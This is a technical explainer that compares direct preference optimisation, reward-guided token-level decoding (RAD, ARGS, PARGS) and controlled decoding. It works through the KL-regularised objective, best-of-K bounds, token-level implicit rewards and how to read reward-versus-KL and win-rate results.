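# Controlled decoding, reward-guided decoding and direct preference optimisation compared

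## Raising a reward while staying close to the original model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), reward-guided decoding and controlled decoding (CD) are techniques for steering a large language model toward answers that people prefer. DPO changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Reward-guided decoding and CD leave the weights alone and influence the choice of each next piece of text during generation. All three start from human judgements about which of two answers is better, and all are meant to raise a measure of quality while keeping the model close to the original. They differ mainly in timing, since DPO is applied before the model goes into use and the other two are applied every time it answers. Most of the trade-offs between them follow from this difference.

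A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus any answer so far, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token and appends it to the prefix, repeating the process until it draws a special end marker. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of these next-token probabilities. In practice, people normally work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Log-probabilities also make steering easy to express. Adding a number c to one token's log-probability, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, multiplies that token's odds against any other token by e^c.

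Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective yields a model that continues text in the manner of its training data rather than one that follows instructions, so developers next apply supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The fine-tuned model is the usual starting point for steering and is called the reference model, π_ref. Developers can then train a reward model and optimise against it, or take a "direct alignment" route such as DPO. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers both options.

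### From preference pairs to a reward model

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Each example in a preference dataset therefore consists of a prompt, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which recurs in this literature, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in such a pair of answers.

To turn choices into scores, researchers lean on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r(x,y) and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

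P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates this hidden score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, describes how developers often build one. They copy the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the copy to minimise −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset. This training pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. For each pair, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

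That loss depends only on the differences between reward scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a given prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. DPO uses this freedom. The standard loss also compares only finished answers, which is a problem when the reward model has to score a partial one.

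Reward models predict human preferences imperfectly. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, which introduced CD, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on the Anthropic data, starting from a small PaLM 2 model. It picked the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and 71% of test pairs. Part of the error probably comes from the labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare DPO summaries with summaries from another method, two people agreed only 65% of the time.

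### The objective and its exact solution

Given a reward model, the obvious move is to make high-scoring answers as likely as possible. That goes wrong if nothing holds it in check, because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it saw in training, and because the model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The usual remedy is a penalty on drift. For each prompt, one looks for the answer distribution π that maximises

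E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E averages over answers drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two distributions coincide. If the steered model gives each of its answers e times the probability that the reference model gives them, the KL is 1 (the unit is the nat). A large β keeps the model close to home; a small β lets it chase the reward. Papers on guided decoding often write the same trade-off with λ = 1/β, the guidance strength. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, describe this objective as the common core of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, controlled decoding and DPO, and take a small KL as a sign that the model has largely kept its original abilities.

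Unusually for machine learning, the objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

π_opt is the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and divided by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the definition of π_opt turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_opt, so π_opt is the unique maximiser. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with π_ref as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

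If a model has two equally likely answers with rewards 0 and 1, then at β = 1 the better answer gets probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, at a KL divergence of 0.11 from the original model. At β = 0.5 it gets 88%. The worse answer keeps some probability for any β above zero.

The sum Z is easy to compute when there are only two possible answers. With real text it runs over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 answers of 100 tokens, which is too many to add up. Working token by token does not remove the difficulty, because the exact probability of the next token under π_opt depends on the exponentiated reward averaged over every way the reference model might finish the answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls this next-token distribution intractable and notes that token-level guided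 methods do not match it. The formula for the solution is known but cannot be computed in practice, so the steering methods approximate it in different ways.

### Where the reward enters

The older method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It samples answers from the model being trained, scores each finished answer with the reward model and subtracts a KL penalty at every token. It then adjusts the weights in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO needs a lot of memory and compute because it holds four models at once (the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a value model) and generates new text at every training step.

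DPO also puts the preference signal into the weights, but it rearranges the formula for π_opt so that a classification loss can train the language model directly on the preference pairs. The trained model then generates text as usual, without a reward model.

Reward-guided decoding leaves the language model frozen. A reward model scores the prefix with each candidate next token attached, and the decoder adds λ times that score to the token's log-probability. The normalising sum now covers only the candidate tokens for one position, so it is easy to compute, but the resulting text may not follow π_opt.

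CD steers generation with a separate network, the prefix scorer. This network learns a value function, which gives the average reward the finished answer would get if the reference model completed it from the current prefix. The decoder can add the predicted reward to the log-probabilities token by token, or sample several blocks of tokens and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. Mudgal and colleagues derive the method from a token-by-token version of the KL objective, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the whole-answer version behind PPO and DPO.

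Published papers don't use these names consistently. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, treat CD as one case of reward-guided generation, and Chittepu and colleagues likewise list it among "token-level reward-guided" methods. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) also includes guidance by cumulative future reward, or value, under the heading "Reward-Guided Decoding". *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) calls the same scorer both a "reward model" and a "value function". Symbols also vary. In Rashid and colleagues' paper, β multiplies the reward, so it plays the role of λ. To interpret a claim about "reward-guided decoding", readers therefore need to know whether the scorer learned to judge finished answers or to predict how unfinished ones will turn out.

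### Best-of-K as the yardstick

Best-of-K is a much cruder way to raise a reward. It samples K complete answers from the reference model, scores them all and returns the best. It needs no training beyond the reward model, and papers on steering routinely include it as a baseline. But every query requires generating K full answers, and the user sees nothing until the last of them is complete.

Its drift from the reference model has a simple ceiling:

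KL ≤ log K − (K − 1)/K.

For K = 10 this comes to 1.40, for K = 100 to 3.62, for K = 1,000 to 5.91. Drift grows only with the logarithm of the effort. Many papers stated the formula as an equality until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is the two-answer model again. Best-of-10 picks the better answer unless all ten draws miss it, so the true KL is about 0.69 and can never exceed log 2 however large K becomes, while the formula goes on rising. The gap closes when each single answer is very improbable, so that ten draws almost never repeat, and long free-form answers usually meet that condition. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to a wider class of generators. There is a ceiling on the win rate as well: judged by the reward itself, best-of-K beats a single draw from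 the reference model at most K/(K + 1) of the time, or 91% for K = 10. (Of eleven draws, the lone one comes out on top one time in eleven.)

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) allows a rough check of how good this crude method is. It models the rewards of candidate answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proves that a KL of D nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2D). At 1.40 nats, the KL of best-of-10, this limit is 1.67σ. The best of ten normal draws averages 1.54σ, so best-of-10 achieves about 92% of the maximum possible gain at that KL, at least when the reward model makes no errors. Claims that a steering method beats best-of-K by a wide margin at equal KL therefore deserve scrutiny, and a more realistic goal is to match best-of-K with fewer samples.

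### How to read the results

Most comparisons plot average reward against KL as the strength of steering varies, which is set by β for DPO, λ for tokenwise guidance and K for best-of-K. A higher curve means more reward for the same KL. The curves flatten because, given the square root in the bound above, doubling the gain takes about four times the KL. Fine-tuning methods need a separate training run for each value of β, and Rafailov and colleagues needed 22 runs in all for one comparison on film reviews.

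On the horizontal axis, Mudgal and colleagues plot an upper bound on the KL for best-of-K and blockwise CD, so those points may sit too far right, which would make these methods look worse than they are. A deeper objection is that KL should not be used to compare how hard different methods have optimised against the reward model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They found that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL than best-of-K for the same gain. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a tiny change in the right place can alter its behaviour a great deal. KL still measures distance from the original model, which is what the objective penalises.

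The other common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the steered model's answer to a baseline answer. The judge is usually a larger language model, GPT-4 for Rafailov and colleagues and PaLM 2-L for Mudgal and colleagues. The baseline in the DPO paper's summarisation test is a human-written summary, while in the CD paper it is the unsteered model, so a 60% win rate in one is not equivalent to 60% in the other. The judge's prompt can also change which method wins. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO in 47% of cases under a simple prompt and 54% under a prompt that also asked for concision, while human raters preferred it in 58%. GPT-4 agreed with individual humans about as often as humans agreed with one another. This supports using GPT-4 as a judge, but gives less reason to trust small differences in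 win rate.

Reporting the reward model's own score would overstate the quality of answers selected by that score, because selection favours answers the model overrates. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in quality, and the other point is noise. Gao and colleagues work through this case, but they also observed true reward falling under heavy optimisation, which this simple case cannot explain. To measure the gap between score and quality, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, labelled comparisons with it, trained smaller proxy models on those labels and optimised against the proxies. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

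This bias affects the methods unequally. Best-of-K and reward-guided decoding use the reward model during generation, so they pick up its errors directly, and CD inherits them through the prefix scorer. DPO in its original form learns from the human pairs without using that reward model. Ranking all the methods by the reward model's score therefore favours the decoding methods. The advantage shrinks if the reward model also labels the pairs for DPO, as in the experiments of Mudgal and colleagues. They used the PaLM 2-L judge for helpfulness and summaries, and in one test the reward was the length of the answer, which can be counted directly.

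## How direct preference optimisation changes the model

The formula for π_opt gives the best language model for a reward function, but it requires the sum Z(x), which is too large to compute. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by using the formula in reverse. They work out which reward function would make a given language model optimal, then adjust the model until that reward function fits the human choices in the preference data.

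### From the optimal model to a loss

Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula for π_opt and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term is β times the log-ratio, a measure of how much more likely the answer is under the optimal model than under the reference model. The second term is still intractable, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) appears in both rewards, and the subtraction removes it:

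P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log[π_opt(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_opt(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The right-hand side contains two language models and no reward function. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π_opt with the model in training, π_θ (θ stands for its weights), and look for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair, that means minimising

L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

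The DPO loss is the loss used to train an ordinary reward model, with the implicit reward, β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], in place of the reward model's score. Anyone who has both the trained model and the reference model can compute this reward to score an answer, so a DPO-trained model can also be used as a reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has exactly one equivalent of this form, provided that β is above zero and the reference model gives every answer some probability. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. The equivalent of this form is the one for which Z(x) = 1. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with rewards 0 and 1, at β = 1, the implicit rewards are −0.62 and 0.38. The gap is still 1, so the predicted preferences and the optimal model stay the same. The theorem shows what the loss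 can represent, but not whether training on a finite set of pairs will find the right reward function, which depends partly on the answers that the pairs cover.

### One pair, and what the gradient does

Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1. The preferred answer is 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is 0.37 times as likely. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. The predicted chance that a person chooses the preferred answer over the rejected one is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. Before training, when the model is identical to the reference model, every pair has a loss of 0.693.

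The odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of e³, about 20, but the prediction has moved only from 50% to 57%, because β = 0.1 reduces the log-ratio gap of 3 to a margin of 0.3. At β = 0.5 the same log-ratios would give a margin of 1.5 and a prediction of 82%. To predict a preference of 88%, the gap has to reach 20 at β = 0.1 but only 4 at β = 0.5, so a smaller β pushes the model further from its starting point. Spread evenly over two answers of 100 tokens each, a gap of 20 changes each token's probability by about 10%. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts, with little tuning. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range in practice.

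Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

−β · σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracket raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ term sets the size of the step according to how badly the implicit reward orders the pair. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.43 for the pair above, 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, and 0.88 if the margin is 2 in the wrong direction. Pairs that the model already orders well therefore have little further effect.

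Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline, which raises the likelihood of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. On Reddit posts, its summaries broke down into the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They attribute this to pushing likelihoods down without limit. DPO's weight only partly restrains this, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the preferred answer's own probability can still fall.

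A training step thus needs the log-probabilities of two existing answers under two models, and doesn't require generating new text. Ideally, the answers come from the reference model. For the Anthropic dialogues, whose source model was unknown, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred answers and used the result as π_ref. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO avoids the noisy reward estimates of PPO, but that no theorem guarantees that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward.

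### Guidance for every token, stored in the weights

The derivation so far treats a whole answer as one choice, but the model produces it token by token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the same loss at the token level. They treat generation as a tree in which each prefix is a state and each token is an action that always leads to the same longer prefix. They assume that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the sum of each answer's per-token rewards. Both answers in a comparison must start from the same prompt and run to the end marker, after which there is no further reward.

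Under these assumptions, reinforcement-learning theory describes the optimal choice of a token a after a prefix s by means of a soft Q-function, Q(s,a). This is the best total still attainable after choosing a, with the KL penalty included. The optimal probabilities are

π_opt(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), with V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/β).

A language model already computes its probabilities in this way. Its final layer outputs a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one. The logits multiplied by β correspond to Q. This holds for any language model, whether or not it was trained with DPO, because there is always some reward function for which its logits are optimal. DPO adjusts the logits so that the corresponding reward function fits the human preferences.

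Comparing the optimal model with the reference model gives the most useful form of the result:

β log[π_opt(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s,a) − V(s),

where V(s,a) is the value of the prefix once a is attached. If the whole reward comes at the end of the answer, V is the soft value: β times the log of the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's continuations. At the prompt itself it equals β log Z(x), the term that cancelled above. Before the final token, then, each log-ratio equals the change in soft value that the token brings about, divided by β.

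For example, suppose β = 1 and the reference model begins its answer with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. After A, half of the continuations receive a reward of 1 and half receive 0; after B, all receive 0. The soft value is 0.62 after A, 0 after B and 0.36 at the prompt. Token A therefore gets a log-ratio of 0.26 and token B one of −0.36, which raises the probability of A from 50% to 65%. Real text has too many continuations to average over during generation. However, a model that DPO had trained to the exact optimum would encode the results in its weights, so ordinary sampling would follow them without extra computation.

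The theory also implies that searching for high-reward text, guided by the matching value function, is equivalent to searching for likely text under the optimal model. *From r to Q* tests this with beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers at once. With a DPO-trained model of 2.8 billion parameters and 256 test prompts from the Reddit summarisation data, five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over one beam. Using more than five beams made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. These results suggest that the trained probabilities contain usable guidance, but also errors that a wider search exploits.

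### What follows about credit for single tokens

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is too. Preferences between complete answers cannot determine how this reward should be divided among the tokens, so each term is not necessarily a measure of that token's quality. The proof shows that DPO can represent any per-token reward function, up to an equivalence. Two such functions are equivalent if one can be obtained from the other by adding Φ(next prefix) − Φ(current prefix) at every token, where Φ is some function of the prefix that is zero at the end of every answer. Over a whole answer, these additions cancel except for one constant that depends on the prompt, so neither the preferences nor the optimal model changes.

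Even at the optimum, the log-ratio measures a change in prospects. In the example above, an answer that starts with A and ends badly gets 0.26 for its first token and −0.62 for the rest. An answer that starts with B gets −0.36 for its first token and 0 for the rest. Both answers earn a reward of 0, and both log-ratios total −0.36. How closely a real model matches these ideal values depends on its training data, as the paper acknowledges.

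There is little direct evidence. *From r to Q* shows a few summaries with deliberately planted errors. In one, a job offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position became $250,000 for a management position. The token log-ratios stood out at both false statements and were nearly unchanged in the rest of the summary. The paper presents this as qualitative evidence that needs larger studies. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a less favourable example, in which DPO assigned nearly uniform rewards across the tokens, catching some obvious errors, such as a wrong number, but missing subtler differences. That paper proposes a rival method, so its choice of example also calls for caution.

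*Se-DPO* (2026) tracks how the ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward changes during training. The ranking grows more like the final one, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints have only limited overlap with the top 20% at the end. A token that stands out at one checkpoint may not stand out at the next, so it is risky to use these scores as fixed labels of importance.

### Offline and online DPO

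In its original form, DPO is offline, meaning that the model trains on pairs collected once and generates nothing during training. The loss can be computed on answers from any source, so developers can reuse public datasets. But as the model changes, the pairs become less representative of its answers, and they may not include the mistakes it now makes. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) notes that the loss on a pair can fall to zero once the rejected answer has become impossible, while other bad answers remain as likely as before.

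Online DPO replaces the fixed set with fresh samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the loop:

1. Generate K answers to each prompt with the current model.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Take the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected.
4. Update the model with the ordinary DPO loss, and repeat.

The reference model normally stays fixed throughout, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026). The source of the labels varies. In a version by Guo and colleagues, described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current model writes two answers and a second language model picks the better one. Other researchers train in rounds. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) generated 16 answers per prompt, trained on the resulting preference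 data, and began the next round from the updated model.

Labels can be unreliable even when the answers are fresh. *D2PO* (2024) points out that the reward model is usually trained on an older, fixed collection of preferences, so its labels may become less accurate as the language model moves away from that collection. Refreshing only the rejected answer in each pair also helps little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that training then comes close to plain supervised fine-tuning on the fixed preferred answers, whose quality limits the result.

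Online DPO, which trains on fresh answers, can do worse than offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set. *CroCo* (2026) compares the two on Danish tasks using EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with the same external reward model labelling the answers in both conditions. Offline DPO gained roughly 0.6 points over the baseline by step 200 and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model learns to exploit the reward model's biases. That explanation is plausible, but results from one model on tasks in one language are not enough to establish it.

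The survey by Wang and colleagues treats the offline and iterative forms of DPO as separate classes, and comparisons of DPO with guided decoding should do the same. In Rafailov and colleagues' main tests, on summaries and dialogue, DPO learned offline from human choices. Mudgal and colleagues used an online DPO baseline, in which the current model generates two answers and their explicit rewards determine the update. They chose this version for a fairer comparison with controlled decoding, since both methods then optimise the same reward. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how DPO performs when trained on a fixed set of human pairs.

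### Turning a given reward into pairs

Offline DPO trains only on preference pairs, and its loss has no input for a reward function. A developer who wants shorter answers or safer ones cannot add a length score or a particular safety classifier's score to the loss. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) observes that new text from the model cannot be used either until it has preference labels. If the people who labelled the pairs preferred long answers, the implicit reward will probably favour length, even if the developer doesn't want it to.

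A reward function can be used to label preference pairs for DPO. For their test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues took 25,000 openings of two to eight tokens and generated four completions of each with a fine-tuned GPT-2-large. They scored the completions with a sentiment classifier and formed all six possible pairs for each opening, 150,000 in total. In each pair, they labelled the more positive completion as preferred. They then ran DPO on these pairs as usual, without using the scores.

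Converting scores into preference labels discards information, because scores of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same label as scores of 0.51 and 0.50. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, therefore treat numerical rewards, which are typical of mathematics and code, as a separate kind of feedback from preference pairs, which are typical of safety and chat quality. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, argue that a binary choice loses the finer detail in an AI judge's score, and their method trains on the score directly.

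Labelling also affects what β means. If labels are drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time. The average loss is then lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 1, and DPO's target is the π_opt of the original reward. If the higher-scoring answer always wins, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, so the strength of steering depends on when training stops as well as on β. Two methods run at the same nominal β may therefore end up at very different distances from the reference model, which is a good reason to compare them at equal measured KL.

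## How a reward model steers decoding token by token

A developer who already has a reward model can add its weighted scores to the log-probabilities of candidate tokens, without turning the scores into preference pairs or retraining the language model. Adding the scores is easy, but getting good ones is harder because most reward models learn from finished answers, and nearly every text they score during generation is unfinished.

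### From attribute classifiers to reward models

The idea is older than preference-trained reward models. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) uses the gradients of an attribute classifier, such as a sentiment detector, to adjust a language model's internal activations as it writes. GeDi (Generative Discriminator) works on the output probabilities instead. It uses a second language model, conditioned on the attribute, to judge how well a text fits, and applies Bayes' rule:

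P(text | attribute) ∝ P(text) · P(attribute | text).

In log form, this adds log P(attribute | text) to the log-probability of the text. This is reward guidance with λ = 1 and the added term as the reward.

In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) replaced the attribute probability with a direct score between 0 and 1. Their method, RAD, takes the k most likely next tokens, appends each to the prefix, scores each resulting sequence and adds λ times that score to the token's logit. Since two scores differ by at most 1, the guidance can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e^λ.

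The scorer is a small GPT-2 model, which Deng and Raffel trained on two million comments rated for toxicity and, for a separate task, on product and film reviews. It learns to predict the rating of the whole text from each prefix. The loss is the squared error, with more weight on longer prefixes. In a three-token text, for example, the prefixes have weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. An average minimises squared error, so the score of a prefix should approach the average rating of texts that begin with it, with somewhat more weight on short texts. RAD's scorer is therefore similar to the prefix scorer in CD, but CD's scorer learns from answers that the reference model completes.

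RAD also saves computation. Its scorer reads only from left to right, so it can reuse its earlier calculations for each new token. With k candidate tokens at each step, it processes about km tokens for an answer of m tokens, compared with about km² for a scorer that starts afresh each time.

### ARGS, line by line

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, applied the same approach to human preferences. ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) uses an ordinary reward model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of finished answers. In the main test, Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned it from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that it would later steer, and it picked the preferred answer in 74.6% of validation pairs. Decoding then repeats these steps:

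1. Run the language model on the prefix and keep the k likeliest next tokens.
2. Append each candidate to the prefix and run the reward model on the result.
3. Multiply the reward by the guidance strength λ (which the ARGS paper writes as w) and add it to the language model's score for that token.
4. Choose the token with the highest total. In the stochastic version, divide the totals by a temperature, apply a softmax and sample.
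5. Append the chosen token to the prefix and go back to step 1, until the answer reaches the desired length.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar, and the two likeliest first tokens are "Yes", with a log-probability of −0.5, and "No", with −1.2. The reward model gives 0.2 to the prefix ending in "Yes" and 1.0 to the one ending in "No". At λ = 0.5 the totals are −0.4 and −0.7, so "Yes" stays ahead. At λ = 1.5 they are −0.2 and 0.3, and the decoder switches to "No". The switch happens at λ = 0.875, where the reward gap of 0.8 multiplied by λ equals the log-probability gap of 0.7. If the decoder samples between these two tokens at a temperature of 1, the chance of "No" rises gradually with λ, from 33% without guidance to 43% at λ = 0.5 and 62% at λ = 1.5.

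Only the gap between the rewards matters, so doubling both would have the same effect as doubling λ. The same λ can therefore steer weakly with one reward model and strongly with another. Because of step 1, no reward is large enough to bring in a token that the language model ranks below the top k.

Khanov and colleagues chose λ = 1.5 and k = 10 for LLaMA. Raising k to 40 made little difference. As λ increased, the average reward rose and then fell, and at high values the answers also became less coherent with their prompts. They hypothesise that strong guidance favours tokens that score well immediately, even when they make the whole answer worse.

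These answers had at most 128 tokens. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) ran ARGS on a benchmark with longer answers. Setting λ to 1.5 produced gibberish, and 0.4 was the largest value they found that did not. They suspect that the reward model misjudges unfinished text. But they had also trained a different reward model, whose scores may have been more spread out, and this could have made the same λ too strong.

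### Why the score of a prefix can be arbitrary

Rashid and colleagues confirmed the suspicion about unfinished text. They proved that a reward model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers and still assign any value to a prefix. The proof treats a text's score as the sum of contributions from its tokens. As with DPO's implicit reward, preferences between finished answers don't determine how the score is divided among the tokens. For a three-token answer with a reward of 1, the contributions could be 0, 0 and 1, or 1, 0 and 0, or 5, −7 and 3. All three give the same loss, but they would steer a decoder differently.

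In the extreme case, every unfinished prefix scores zero and the whole reward arrives with the last token. Candidates for every earlier token tie, so the guided model samples exactly as the reference model would until the last token. These scores correctly record when the reward arrives, but guiding earlier tokens requires a forecast of the final reward.

The theorem concerns what the loss leaves undetermined, and a trained network won't necessarily behave so badly. It was trained on finished answers of many lengths, so it may score a prefix sensibly, as if it were a short answer. ARGS raised the average reward by about 20% over greedy decoding in the main test, which would be hard to explain if its prefix scores were pure noise.

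Rashid and colleagues also ran a small check. They took 40 pairs of Reddit summaries, left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the others off at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. A reward model trained on finished answers agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is no better than chance. This is suggestive at best, because there were only about ten pairs at each length, and fewer after removing ties. People may also find it hard to say which of two fragments will turn out better.

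The criticism doesn't fit RAD, whose loss gives every prefix a target, although Rashid and colleagues at one point apply it to RAD as well as ARGS.

### Training on prefixes: PARGS

The repair that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train on prefixes directly. Their method, PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling), cuts both answers in a preference pair to the same length i and lets the pieces inherit the label of the full answers. The loss for that length is

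−log σ(r(x, first i tokens of y_w) − r(x, first i tokens of y_l)).

If one answer is shorter, it is padded to match the other. Using every possible prefix would take a lot of computation, so Rashid and colleagues drew a random sample 1.5 to 2 times the size of the original dataset. In their summarisation test, increasing the sample to three times the dataset's size brought no further gain. Decoding follows the ARGS steps, but samples the next token instead of choosing it greedily.

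They argue that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores gives the chance that an answer starting with one prefix beats an answer starting with the other. In the earlier example, the reference model opens with A or B equally often, half of the answers after A earn a reward of 1, and all other answers earn 0. An answer that opens with A beats one that opens with B 73% of the time if it earns the reward and 50% if it doesn't, or 61.6% overall. The prefix scores therefore differ by 0.47. Exact steering at β = 1 needs the soft values, which differ by 0.62, so PARGS favours A here, but a little too weakly.

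A single score per prefix cannot always reproduce these chances, however flexible the model is. Suppose a "risky" opening leads to a reward of 3 or −3 with equal probability, a "flat" opening always leads to 0 and a "good" opening always leads to 1. The risky opening beats the flat one half the time, so the two should have equal scores. The good opening beats the flat one 73% of the time, so equal scores would imply that it also beats the risky one 73% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. The trained scores are therefore a compromise, and openings whose rewards vary widely are the hardest to score.

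Decoding also relies on comparisons that are rare in the training data. The decoder compares prefixes that are identical except for their last token, but the two answers in a preference pair usually diverge within a few words.

With PARGS, average reward also rises with λ only up to a point. In the summarisation test with k = 10, average reward under a separate reward model fell from 3.88 at λ = 2 to 2.65 at λ = 2.5. Strong guidance can therefore lower reward even when the reward model is trained on prefixes.

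### What PARGS still gets wrong

Rashid and colleagues prove that PARGS does not sample from a single optimal distribution. For each prefix length i, the KL objective with the prefix score as the reward has an optimal distribution, which gives each prefix a probability proportional to π_ref times exp(λr). The next-token probabilities under PARGS are proportional to the optimal distribution for prefixes of length i divided by the one for prefixes of length i − 1. This ratio would be an ordinary conditional probability if both came from one distribution over full answers, but in general they do not. In the example with openings A and B, A has a probability of 61.6% under the optimum for one-token prefixes and 65% under the optimum for finished answers.

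Rashid and colleagues regard this as a compromise needed to make the method workable, since the exact next-token distribution is intractable. Their proof depends only on the sampling formula, not on how the scores were learned, so it applies equally to ARGS. The ratio describes the form of these methods but doesn't measure the quality of the scores.

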